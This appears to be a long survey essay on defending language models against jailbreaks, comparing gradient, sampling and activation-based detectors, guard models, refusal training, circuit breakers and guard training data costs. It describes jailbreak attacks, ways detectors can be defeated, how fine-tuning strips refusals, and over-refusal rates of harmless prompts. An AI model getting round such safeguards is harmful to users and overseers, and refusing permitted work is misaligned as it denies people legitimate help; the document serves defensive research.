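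GradSafe needs no training only if one doesn't count the refusal training that Meta had already given Llama 2, which is the source of GradSafe's signal. On a version of Llama 2 that had not yet gone through safety training, GradSafe's AUPRC on XSTest was 0.574, not far above the 0.44 expected from guessing. The method is therefore useful to anyone running a well-trained chatbot, but it offers little to someone whose model refuses badly, who presumably needs a detector most.

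The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks and one specialised guard, the first Llama Guard. GradSafe needs the protected model's weights and a backward pass for every prompt, and its score doesn't indicate which kind of harm is involved. Speed matters less in the second use Xie and colleagues had in mind, screening the data customers upload to fine-tune a model, because nobody is waiting for a reply.

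### Other signals in the same model

Several other groups have looked for a signal that is more reliable than GradSafe's or needs less data or compute. Their methods differ a good deal in how much data they actually use.

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, observed that a chatbot's replies are partly random, so it may refuse a harmful prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. They defined a "refusal loss" as 1 minus the probability of a refusal. To estimate it, their detector has the model answer the prompt N times and searches the replies for stock refusal phrases. If six replies out of ten are refusals, the estimate, f, is 0.4. The detector blocks any prompt with f below 0.5.

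Prompts that pass go on to a second test. The detector adds small random changes to the embedding of the prompt (the numbers that represent its words inside the model), estimates the refusal loss again each time, and works out how steeply the loss changes. For P random directions u₁ to u_P and a step size μ, the estimated gradient is

g = Σ [(f(e + μuᵢ) − f(e)) ÷ μ] × uᵢ

where e is the original embedding. Hu and colleagues found that this gradient tends to be larger around harmful prompts, so the detector blocks a prompt if the length of g exceeds a threshold. It is a noisy measurement. With ten replies and their step size of 0.02, a single reply that changes from an answer to a refusal counts as a slope of −5.

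Unlike GradSafe, Gradient Cuff needs no unsafe examples. Hu and colleagues used only harmless questions, taken from a public chatbot comparison site, and set the threshold so that the detector would refuse no more than 5% of them. On Llama 2 it then caught 88.3% of jailbreaks and refused 2.2% of harmless test questions, while Llama Guard 2 caught 76.0% and refused 4.0%. On Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama 2, Llama Guard 2 caught more jailbreaks, 77.3% against 74.3%. Most of Gradient Cuff's detections on Vicuna depended on its second test, since the first alone caught only 29.6%. Gradient Cuff needs less data but more computation. With ten replies and ten directions, it can need 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 replies to judge one prompt.

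Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, used a number that the model computes anyway, the probability of the most likely first token of its reply. They noticed that this probability tends to be lower when a model answers a jailbreak than when it answers an ordinary question, so their detector flags prompts for which it is low.

The raw probability is unreliable, though. On one kind of attack against the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, it gave an AUC of 0.05. AUC here is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a random jailbreak is scored as more suspicious than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5, so at 0.05 the model was nearly always more confident on the jailbreaks than on the harmless prompts. Rescaling the probabilities and putting a short encouraging instruction before every prompt, such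 as telling the model it is a good assistant, raised the AUC to 0.94. The instruction seems to raise the model's confidence much more on harmless prompts than on jailbreaks.

The rescaling divides all the logits by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities, which can change which of two prompts gets the more confident reply. Chen and colleagues compare a prompt whose possible first tokens have logits of 10, 9 and 1 with another whose logits are 10, 8 and 8. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.731 and 0.787, so the second prompt gets the more confident reply. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.619 and 0.576, so the first does. A higher temperature lowers the top probability more when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the alternatives, as the researchers found it often was for jailbreaks.

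The method outscored GradSafe in nearly all of the tests on six models. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the AUC on one set of handwritten jailbreaks was 0.964 against 0.939. The method takes hardly any extra time, and it works on closed models whose makers reveal token probabilities. But "free" refers only to computation, as the method still uses data. Chen and colleagues chose the best temperature for each model on training data, and a stronger variant learns its opening instruction from half of the jailbreak prompts of two kinds. That variant raised the AUC on one attack against the smaller Vicuna from 0.80 to nearly 1, and on an attack absent from its training from 0.86 to 0.93, so examples of jailbreaks did help. The researchers also concede that an attacker who knows both the detector and the model's weights can defeat it.

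*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different form of prompted judge, an approach that Xie and colleagues had found inadequate. The protected model grades each prompt from 0 to 100, and the score is the average of all possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, rather than just the grade it would write. This is done twice, once for how malicious the prompt is (m) and once for how benign it is (b), and the final score is ½m + ½(100 − b). The detector blocks any prompt that scores above 50, so a prompt with an m of 80 and a b of 30 is blocked with a score of 75.

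SelfGrader requires no training, but its grading instructions contain a set of example prompts with their grades. The detector let through 2.5% of jailbreaks and blocked 1.9% of harmless prompts with these examples, but let through 70% of jailbreaks without them. When Zhang and colleagues generated new examples five times, the share of jailbreaks that got through varied by no more than half a percentage point. The second question also matters, because a model that graded only maliciousness blocked 29% of the harmless prompts. So an untuned model can apparently classify prompts precisely if it gets a few examples and the detector uses more than its one-word answer.

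Among detectors that use the model's own signals, those that read hidden states, the activations inside the model, need the most data. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) describes one for small models that run on phones and similar devices. It takes one layer's activation at the last token of the prompt and passes it to a support vector machine, a classifier that finds a boundary between two groups of labelled examples and classifies a new point by comparing it with them. The similarity between two activations u and v is exp(−γ‖u − v‖²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that γ controls. The model has to process the prompt anyway, so the detector adds little computation.

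To train this classifier, however, Mia and colleagues need labelled sets of harmless prompts and jailbreaks, and they need to repeat the process for every model because activations differ. They choose the layer by trying several and keeping the one that best separates the two sets. In their activation plots, harmless prompts and elaborate jailbreaks form distinct clusters, while plainly worded harmful requests partly overlap with the harmless ones. The detector leaves the protected model's weights unchanged and its classifier is far smaller than Llama Guard, but it still has to be trained on labelled data, much like the linear probes that guard builders use.

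### Comparisons with newer guards

Guards have improved since the first Llama Guard, so GradSafe's original comparison is of little help with the choice an operator faces now. *SoK* (2025), a survey and benchmark of jailbreak defences, includes two later guards, WildGuard (2024) and GuardReasoner (2025). GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The benchmark runs nine kinds of attack against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues used six of those attacks on the same model. The table gives the average share of jailbreaks that each detector failed to flag when it judged prompts alone, and the attack success rate for the whole system in the *SoK* benchmark.

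| Detector | Jailbreaks missed, *SoK* | Attack success rate, *SoK* | Jailbreaks missed, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | – |
| Llama Guard | 70.4% | 22.7% | 70.1% |
| GradSafe | 64.0% | 22.4% | 62.9% |
| WildGuard | 35.2% | 14.3% | 39.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 28.0% | 13.5% | 24.1% |
| Gradient Cuff | 26.9% | 14.8% | 7.7% |
| SelfGrader | – | – | 2.5% |

GradSafe slightly outperforms the first Llama Guard, but both newer guards miss far fewer jailbreaks. GradSafe flagged 36% of the jailbreaks but lowered the attack success rate by only 1.3 percentage points, so most of the attempts it caught must have been ones that would have failed anyway. The same is true of the first Llama Guard. The newer guards' advantage may come partly from stricter thresholds, since in *SoK* both blocked more of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts than GradSafe did.

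The table supports the general idea of using the model's own signals more than it supports GradSafe. Gradient Cuff matches the best guard in the first test and does much better in the second, but it is slow, and it wrongly refused 8.3% of ordinary instructions, the highest such rate of any method in *SoK*. Its two results are also hard to reconcile, because with the same protected model it missed 65% of attempts in the first test and 0.3% in the second on one attack that spreads a request over several turns. A different threshold might explain this. SelfGrader has the best figure of all, but that figure comes from its designers, and I would want an outside test before preferring it to a guard.

 

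*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain why GradSafe did so well in 2024 and so poorly here. The researchers first tested detectors on plainly worded requests, 417 harmful and 417 harmless, on matching topics. GradSafe caught about 98% of the harmful requests, slightly more than Llama Guard, but it also flagged 12% of the harmless ones, compared with Llama Guard's 6%. On jailbreaks, it detected anywhere from none to 98% depending on the type of attack, and the researchers judged it weak in nearly half the cases. XSTest, like the first test, consists of short, plain requests. GradSafe seems to be good at recognising plainly worded harmful requests but much less dependable on the disguised ones that a jailbreak detector has to catch.

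The same study tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as a prompted judge. It caught 99% of the plain harmful requests and nearly all the jailbreaks of most kinds, but also flagged 14% of the harmless requests. Each check cost about one cent. The false alarm rate is still a problem, but it is far lower than that of Llama 2, which flagged three quarters of the safe prompts in XSTest.

### Real conversations

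The most damaging evidence against GradSafe comes from a study co-written by Minghong Fang, one of GradSafe's own authors. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta and Masoudi (2026) applied GradSafe to multi-turn conversations on Llama 3.1 8B. The attacks were 537 jailbreak conversations written by people. The harmless conversations came in two sets: 183 written by a language model on topics such as cooking and travel, and 2,000 real ones from WildChat of about the same lengths as the attacks.

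GradSafe had an AUC of 0.98 against the invented conversations when it scored three user turns at a time, but only 0.76 against the real ones from WildChat. The threshold that worked best on the invented set flagged 9% of those conversations and 91% of the real ones. Some of the WildChat conversations contain jailbreak templates, which Sheta and Masoudi deliberately left in, so a few of these flags may have been justified, but hardly enough to change the conclusion.

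The researchers recommend that operators choose a new threshold using real traffic. This fixes the false refusals, but the scores for attacks and harmless conversations still overlap. GradSafe worked best when it scored each turn separately and kept the highest score, and it then caught 51% of the attacks when allowed to block 10% of harmless conversations. None of the three modifications the researchers tried improved on the version they started from. GradSafe may need only four prompts to find its signal, but it needs a good sample of real conversations before anyone can use it. Setting a guard's thresholds requires the same kind of sample.

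The gradient signal also carries over poorly to other models. Sheta and Masoudi repeated the setup on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, computing new reference gradients for that model, and got an AUC between 0.55 and 0.59. Scoring turns separately, the best choice on Llama, was among the worst on Qwen. Nobody seems to know in advance which models will have a usable gradient signal.

Published results conflict on one family of automated multi-turn attacks. GradSafe detected 97% of them in tests by Xin and colleagues, but Sheta and Masoudi found that it did no better than chance. Sheta and Masoudi counted only successful attacks, whereas Xin and colleagues counted every attempt, most of which failed. A detector that mainly catches failed attacks would produce both results, although the two studies also used different models.

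Llama Guard 3 did worse than GradSafe in the multi-turn study, with an AUC of about 0.45 on the human-written attacks. This is weak evidence for GradSafe, because the researchers showed Llama Guard 3 only the user's side of each conversation, and Meta built it to read the replies too. The researchers say the result reflects this mismatch.

### What guard builders can answer

Guard builders' strongest reply is that the objection compares a new method with an old guard. WildGuard and GuardReasoner both stop many more jailbreaks than GradSafe, so the data and training do improve protection. The same guard can also protect many models, while users of a gradient or activation detector must set it up again, and check that it works at all, whenever the protected model changes. Customers of a closed model usually can't read its gradients or activations.

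A second reply is that GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and the others in this group check the prompt before the model has answered. A guard that also checks the answer can catch harm that appears only there, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. Labelling also takes less work now that language models can write the examples.

These replies work better against GradSafe than against SelfGrader, which needs no gradients, hidden states or second model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, SelfGrader used about 0.6 gigabytes of extra memory, while Llama Guard used 22. SelfGrader is a serious alternative for a small company that already runs an open model, provided the results hold on real conversations like those on which GradSafe's threshold failed.

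Companies that build guards, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have adopted part of the critics' idea by adding classifiers that read the protected model's activations. Both companies still train these classifiers, so they accept that the model contains a useful signal but not that four examples are enough to find it.

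## The case for building the defence into the model

Supporters of built-in defences agree with Xie and colleagues that a chatbot already contains a useful signal about which requests are dangerous, but they want to train the model to act on that signal rather than attach a detector to it. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from the Korean university KAIST, reports results for seven reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The models were nearly perfect at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when asked to do so, but they answered most of the harmful requests they received in the ordinary way.

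If the protected model can already recognise a harmful request, a guard looks like a second, usually smaller model relearning the same thing. Wei and colleagues argue that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, which also favours using the protected model as the judge. A built-in defence needs nothing extra running beside the model, and anyone who copies the weights copies the defence. Refusals improved greatly between OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that this approach can still improve.

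### Training a model to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. A developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and trains the model to minimise −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the refusal. The developer also has to mix in ordinary conversations, or the model will learn to refuse everything.

Preference learning uses two answers to each prompt, one marked as better. In a common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and measures how far training has moved the log-probability of each answer. If w is the change for the preferred answer and l the change for the other, the loss is −ln σ(β(w − l)), where σ is the sigmoid function and β is a constant. Before training, both changes are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer is a refusal and the other is harmful, then with β at 0.1, raising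 the refusal's log-probability by 3 and lowering the harmful answer's by 7 reduces the loss to 0.31.

Adversarial training keeps the same kind of loss, but the developer also collects or generates jailbreaks and trains the model to refuse them. This can teach the model too narrow a lesson. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) trained a Llama model on one machine-optimised type of attack. The attack success rate fell from 15% to 2%, but the refusal rate on plainly toxic prompts also fell, from 88.5% to 66%. The model had apparently learned to recognise the form of the attack but become worse at recognising harm in the request.

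All three methods spend their compute on training. Afterwards the model needs no more computation per token than it did before.

### Changing the model's internal activations

Because attackers can always find new wording, some researchers work on the activations inside the model instead. In latent adversarial training, the developer looks for a small change δ to the activations h that makes the model most likely to comply with a harmful prompt x, then trains the parameters θ so that the model refuses anyway:

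minimise over θ [ maximum over δ of −ln p(refusal | x, h + δ) ], with the size of δ limited

Activations are continuous numbers, so a gradient gives the direction in which to change them, whereas a search over words has to try substitutions. Park and colleagues describe a variant based on the fact that many kinds of jailbreak weaken the same internal signal for refusal. Developers remove that signal during training and teach the model to refuse without it.

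Circuit breakers are meant to disrupt the activations that a model uses to produce harmful text. Training pushes the cosine similarity between the model's original and new activations on harmful text towards 0, while keeping its activations on ordinary text close to their original values. If the model starts a harmful answer, it should then become incoherent or stop.

Park and colleagues' method, ASGuard, repairs one known weakness at a time. They chose a simple kind of rewording that got past several open models. They then used gradients to find the attention heads (the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that were active only when the rewording succeeded. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they found 11 such heads out of 1,024.

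They then learned a scaling factor for each of the 128 numbers that a head outputs. For example, factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 turn an output of (2, −1, 4) into (2, −0.5, 0.4). Llama needs only 1,408 of these factors, and a developer can fold them into the existing weights without adding computation at run time. But with scaling alone, one model, Google's Gemma 2, fell from 72.2 to 50.3 on the general-knowledge test MMLU. So the researchers finally fine-tuned the whole model on refusals with the scaling in place, then removed the scaling. This is meant to make the model learn a way to refuse that doesn't depend on the vulnerable heads.

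The table compares ASGuard with other built-in defences against this rewording. "Refused" is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts that the model refused, so the figures for everyday requests would be much lower.

| Method | Llama 3.1, attack success | Llama 3.1, refused | Qwen2.5, attack success | Qwen2.5, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 42% | 28.9% | 51% | 12.9% |
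| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 47% | 38.8% |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 0% | 98.5% |
| DPO | 38% | 33.2% | 49% | 15.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 84.8% | 47% | 13.1% |
| ASGuard | 8% | 66.8% | 8% | 70.5% |

Every method that stopped most of the attacks also caused far more false refusals. With ASGuard, false refusals on Qwen2.5 rose from 12.9% to 70.5%, which is hard to reconcile with Park and colleagues' claim that it minimises them. ASGuard still compares well with cruder training. When the researchers applied the same procedure to randomly chosen heads in Llama, attack success fell to 5% but false refusals reached 89%.

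The fine-tuning took little data, with 1,000 examples for Llama and Qwen2.5 and 5,000 for the other two models, and ran on two Nvidia H100 chips. The analysis of heads is harder to reuse, because each of the four models had its own list of vulnerable heads. The researchers also found new lists for two other kinds of attack on the same Llama model, and these shared only one head with the first list.

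### Teaching the model a written policy

When a model learns from examples of refusals, it has to infer the rule behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames this for poor data efficiency and badly drawn boundaries, and describes a way to teach the model the text of the policy itself. Unlike gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives its policy at run time, the resulting model carries the policy in its weights. OpenAI used these steps for its o-series reasoning models:

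1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give the model prompts sorted by safety category, with the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, and let it reason and answer.
3. Score the results with a second model that can read the policy, and discard the poor ones.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune on what is left. The reasoning still refers to the policy, so the model has to learn its content.
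5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as part of the reward.

Nobody has to write the answers by hand, but the developer still needs the categorised prompts and has to pay for all the generated text. Leaving the policy in every prompt would be simpler, but *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) points out that this makes inputs long and replies slow, and that the model may miss the relevant instruction.

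OpenAI reported that its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless prompts. However, o1 was more capable in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the policy training.

Researchers have since looked for versions that need fewer resources and work on open models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* covers using a strong reasoning model to write training examples for a weaker one. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) replaces the detailed policy with short safety codes and example cases.

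AltTrain, the method from the KAIST group, needs even less data and compute. The group attributes harmful answers to the structure of the reasoning that models learn from maths and coding problems, which goes straight from understanding a task to solving it. AltTrain inserts a sentence between these two steps that assesses whether the request is harmful and why. If the request is harmful, the reasoning ends there. The training set has only 1,000 examples, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless, drawn at random from a public collection. GPT-4o wrote the harmfulness judgements, and training an 8-billion-parameter model took about an hour on one workstation graphics card.

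On a model of that size distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 83.5% to 4.8% across six tests, most of them jailbreaks. False refusals on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 14%. The results depended heavily on the mix of examples. With no harmless examples, the model refused 85% of XSTest's safe prompts, and with 500 harmless examples out of 1,000, it answered 74% of the harmful requests. Increasing the set to 3,000 examples cut false refusals to 2.4%, while the share of harmful requests answered was 4.7%. This is the best evidence that a built-in defence can work with little data and compute and few false refusals, though it comes from the method's designers and rests on one small test of false refusals.

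*SAVeR2* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one of the more data- and compute-intensive approaches, used reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each training prompt, and GPT-4o grades them on whether the reasoning assesses safety, whether any harmful content appears, whether the answer matches the reasoning, and whether it is useful. Training then makes the better answers more likely. The method starts with 100 worked examples. Training small models then took 1,000 to 3,000 prompts and eight Nvidia H200 chips, while training the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, took 15,000 prompts and 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips.

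Luo and Han (2026) say in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* that retraining is often infeasible for practitioners. This is clearly true of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, but much less so of the 8-billion-parameter models that small companies tend to run.

### What the training does to everything else

*Safety Tax* (2025) named a recurring problem in this work: training a model to reason weakens its refusals, and training it to refuse again makes it reason less well. For example, a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four maths and coding tests fell from 72.6% to 55.8% after In and colleagues trained it on refusals containing almost no reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts to avoid this problem, such as training on better examples of safety reasoning and freezing the parameters that matter most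 for reasoning.

Sun and colleagues try to remove the conflict mathematically. At each training step they compute a gradient for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the dot product g_s · g_r is negative, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse, so they replace g_s with

g_s − [(g_s · g_r) ÷ |g_r|²] × g_r

which removes the part that opposes g_r. Suppose g_s is (−3, 4) and g_r is (2, 0). Their dot product is −6 and |g_r|² is 4, so the corrected safety gradient is (−3, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4), which no longer works against reasoning. The guarantee covers only small steps, and only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

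In practice it worked fairly well. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on maths, coding and knowledge tests fell from 65.5% to 64.8%, although its score on one of the two coding tests fell by six points. False refusals were the bigger problem. The version with the best safety scores refused an average of 48% of harmless prompts across three test sets, up from 5% before training. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22%, but the model then resisted 95.6% of one set of jailbreaks, down from 98.4%.

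Other methods show the same pattern. Independent groups have confirmed it for STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples of reasoning about a policy. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model refused 30% of XSTest's safe prompts in tests by both Sun et al. (up from 3%) and In et al. (up from 0%). *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports 36.4%, up from 1.6%.

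Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) at Princeton made the broadest comparison in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They tested six training methods and three methods that insert text into a model's reasoning, using harmful prompts they chose for their difficulty. The table gives some of their results for two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, harmful answered | Qwen3-8B, harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B, harmful answered | GPT-OSS-20B, harmless refused |
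|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 6.0% | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% | 45.5% | 71.7% | 14.8% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% | 37.8% | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% | 18.8% | 52.3% |
| Inserted safety reminder | 68.2% | 13.5% | 22.5% | 48.8% |

On Qwen3-8B, each method reduced harmful answers and increased false refusals. On GPT-OSS-20B, which was already cautious, STAR-1 reduced false refusals but nearly tripled the share of harmful prompts that the model answered. R1-ACT, an earlier method from the KAIST group that also teaches a harmfulness check, increased both harmful answers and false refusals on GPT-OSS-20B in this outside test. AltTrain's good results therefore need a similar test on other models.

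### Tokens on every request

A model that reasons about policy before each answer has to write out that reasoning, which can take as much compute as running a guard. In the earlier example, a guard with 8 billion parameters runs beside a protected model with 200 billion. The guard uses 16 trillion FLOPs to read 1,000 tokens of conversation, which is only enough compute for the protected model to write 40 tokens, or about two short sentences. Writing those 40 tokens also takes longer than the guard's reading.

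AltTrain keeps its reasoning close to that length, with an average of 69 tokens per query reported by In and colleagues. The methods they compared it with used two to ten times as many. Since no model could solve a hard maths problem in 69 tokens, the figure presumably comes from harmful requests, where the reasoning stops early. On harmless requests, AltTrain should need little extra compute beyond generating the added sentence.

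The Princeton results raise doubts about whether longer reasoning is worth the extra compute. Ri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning, before the model had written any argument. The probe predicted from these activations alone whether the model would finally refuse, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.95 on four open models. The researchers also cut the reasoning off after its first fifth and generated several continuations, which nearly always led to the same decision. Between 71% and 92% of the apparent reversals in the reasoning text had no measurable effect on the outcome.

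Switching the reasoning off left the usual decision unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model did better on both harmful and harmless prompts with the reasoning on. An early decision can still be a good one, since many requests are easy to judge. The models tested also had at most about 20 billion parameters. But the findings suggest that policy training may work mainly by changing the model's initial decision, in which case much of the reasoning at run time uses compute without making the model safer.

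### Protective system prompts

The built-in defence that needs the least data and compute leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a standing instruction to behave responsibly. It needs no training, and the model reads only a few extra words. Luo and Han tested one such instruction, Self-Reminder, and found that it cut attack success by 18.1% on average. This is a relative figure, so a rate of 50% would fall to about 41%. The quality of ordinary answers, measured by how often a judge preferred them to a reference model's, fell by 6.7%. When the prompt also included examples of refusals, attack success fell by 30.5% and quality by 13.9%.

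The same instruction can work well on one model and fail on another. *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Self-Reminder had no effect on Vicuna, where 71% of attacks succeeded with or without it, but reduced the rate on Llama 2 from 33% to 1.4%. Presumably a reminder can only bring out refusals that the model learned in earlier training. For reasoning models, In and colleagues found that even an instruction to check the user's intent first was not enough, because a model could write that a request was harmful and then carry it out.

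Mo and colleagues wanted a prompt that depended less on human guesswork, so they had a computer search for one. Their method alternates between improving an attack string and improving a protective prefix of 15 tokens. The prefix has to make the model refuse harmful prompts under attack and still answer harmless ones, and a weight α balances the two aims:

loss = α × (loss on harmless answers) + (1 − α) × (loss on refusals)

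The search used 25 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. The prompt it found reduced average attack success on Vicuna from 71% to 1.8%, with no loss on a test of conversational ability. The Vicuna models are old, however, and similar prompts have since done badly in other tests. Luo and Han tested two other computer-optimised strings. Each cut attack success by only about 2%, and they reduced answer quality by 7% and 16%.

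### When anyone can download the weights

If a company publishes a model's weights, whoever downloads them has to install a guard model such as Llama Guard separately, and someone who wants harmful answers can leave it out. The strongest practical argument for built-in defences is that refusals come with every copy of the model, including those run by people who have given no thought to safety. The counterargument is that anyone with the weights can also retrain the model until the refusals are gone.

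Training can remove a model's refusals even when nobody intends it. In *Safety Tax*, models lost refusals while learning to reason. Training on the 1,000 examples in STAR-1 removed many of GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, although the dataset was meant to make models safer. A built-in defence is therefore unlikely to hold against someone who is trying to remove it.

For open models, a built-in defence mainly protects against casual misuse and careless deployment. An operator who fine-tunes such a model for an honest purpose should retest its refusals afterwards. That fine-tuning would not change a separate text-based guard, but only an operator who wants a guard will run one.

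## How much data a guard model needs

The largest published training set for guard models is more than 250 times the size of the smallest, so it is hard to say whether guards need too much data without knowing how well those trained on the larger sets perform. The cost of the data also depends on who labels it, since a chemist's labels cost far more than a language model's.

### Who labels the examples

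| Guard | Year | Examples | Source of the examples and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 2023 | 13,997, of which about 10,500 for training | Labels from Meta's in-house red team |
| WildGuard | 2024 | 86,759 | Mostly generated by GPT-4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 2025 | 34,248, of which 1,984 for testing | 12 human annotators and three language models |
| Qwen3Guard | 2025 | 1.19 million | Alibaba's in-house data |
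| PolyGuard | 2025 | 1.91 million | A collection in 17 languages |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 2026 | 2.80 million | Alibaba's in-house data and an open training set |

The figures for WildGuard and the three largest sets come from *TRACE*. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built the smallest set, described in *Llama Guard*, by taking prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and using a Llama model to write replies, some of them refusals. Meta's red-teamers then labelled the prompt and the reply in each pair as safe or unsafe and assigned each a category.

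The model in *WildGuard* (2024) detects harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals, so its training data has to cover all three. According to *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 generated about 85% of that data, which restricts commercial use, and the data contains little about suicide or the sexual abuse of children. The dataset in *AEGIS2.0*, from Nvidia, is meant for companies that need data they can legally use in commercial products.

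Aegis 2.0 has the best-documented human labelling of these sets, but language models produced some of its labels and replies. About three annotators judged each conversation as a whole, and they agreed roughly 74% of the time. If a user asks how to poison someone and the chatbot refuses, the whole conversation is labelled unsafe even though the reply is fine. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on the replies in unsafe conversations, which made the resulting guard much better at judging replies. Another model wrote 5,200 refusals, because the one that had supplied most of the replies complied too often.

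In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined 32,460 examples from nine existing datasets and relabelled them with models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. All three models agreed on 20,133 examples, or 62%, and people labelled the rest. This saves most of the human labour, but nobody reviews an example when all three models make the same mistake on it.

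### What labelling costs

Aegis 2.0 contains 86,736 human judgements. If each took one minute and an annotator costs $20 an hour, the work would take 1,446 hours and cost about $28,900, or a third of a dollar per judgement. Nvidia also audited 10–15% of each batch. If an audit costs as much as the original judgement, the total rises to at most about $33,000, excluding the cost of recruiting people and writing guidelines.

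With three judgements each, this comes to about $1 per example. Labelling a set as large as Qwen3Guard's this way would cost $1.2 million, and labelling one as large as YuFeng-XGuard's would cost $2.8 million. Using models to label the data would cost far less, about $3,600 for 1.19 million examples, if three models each read 1,000 tokens per example at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens.

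The cost of human labelling depends heavily on the subject. At $100 an hour and five minutes per judgement, a chemist costs $8.33 for each one, so three judgements on each of 10,000 examples would cost $250,000. A dataset of that size about nerve agents could therefore cost several times as much as all of Aegis 2.0.

### What more data buys

The cleanest way to measure how much data a guard model needs is to train the same model on different amounts of the same data. Anthropic did this in 2025 with classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and measured how many harmful texts each one caught at a fixed false positive rate. The classifiers trained on larger subsets were substantially more robust.

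Anthropic also varied the number of augmentation methods, such as translation and paraphrase, and found that using more of them generally helped. It ran this test with a quarter of the training text, so the gain seems to come from variety rather than volume. Both results are relative amounts, so they don't give other developers a target number of examples.

The kind of data can matter as much as the amount. Adding synthetic examples of permitted subjects, such as school chemistry, improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers already had a pool of ordinary harmless text. Harmless examples help because a classifier that gives harmless chemistry lower scores can use a lower threshold, which catches more attacks without blocking more harmless chemistry.

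When Anthropic built its chemical-weapons classifiers, it left out examples from automated red-teaming because the supposedly harmless ones were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels noisy. It also warns that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse.

Comparisons between finished guards are harder to interpret. *TRACE* tested 18 of them on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and on the reasoning and final answers that four models wrote in response. The table gives some of the F1 scores as percentages.

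| Guard | Training examples | Prompts | Reasoning | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 7B | about 10,500 | 39.9 | 24.3 | 34.7 |
| WildGuard, 7B | 86,759 | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 |
| PolyGuard, 8B | 1.91 million | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 1.19 million | 85.5 | 71.8 | 81.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 2.80 million | 88.2 | 76.6 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 1.19 million | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 |
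| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 2.80 million | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 |

WildGuard comes within about two points of the larger Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard models on prompts, although they had 14 and 32 times as many training examples. It is 14 to 16 points behind them on final answers. The newer guards also started from better base models, which could account for much of that gap. Llama Guard's very low scores are probably also partly due to its policy, because its six categories are narrower than the benchmark's nine.

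Qwen3Guard-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B share a base model, Qwen3-8B, but YuFeng-XGuard was trained on 2.35 times as many examples. It scored no better on prompts, 2.5 points better on final answers and 8.5 points better on reasoning. *TRACE* suggests that more data may help, but notes that data quality, labelling methods and fine-tuning details could also explain the differences.

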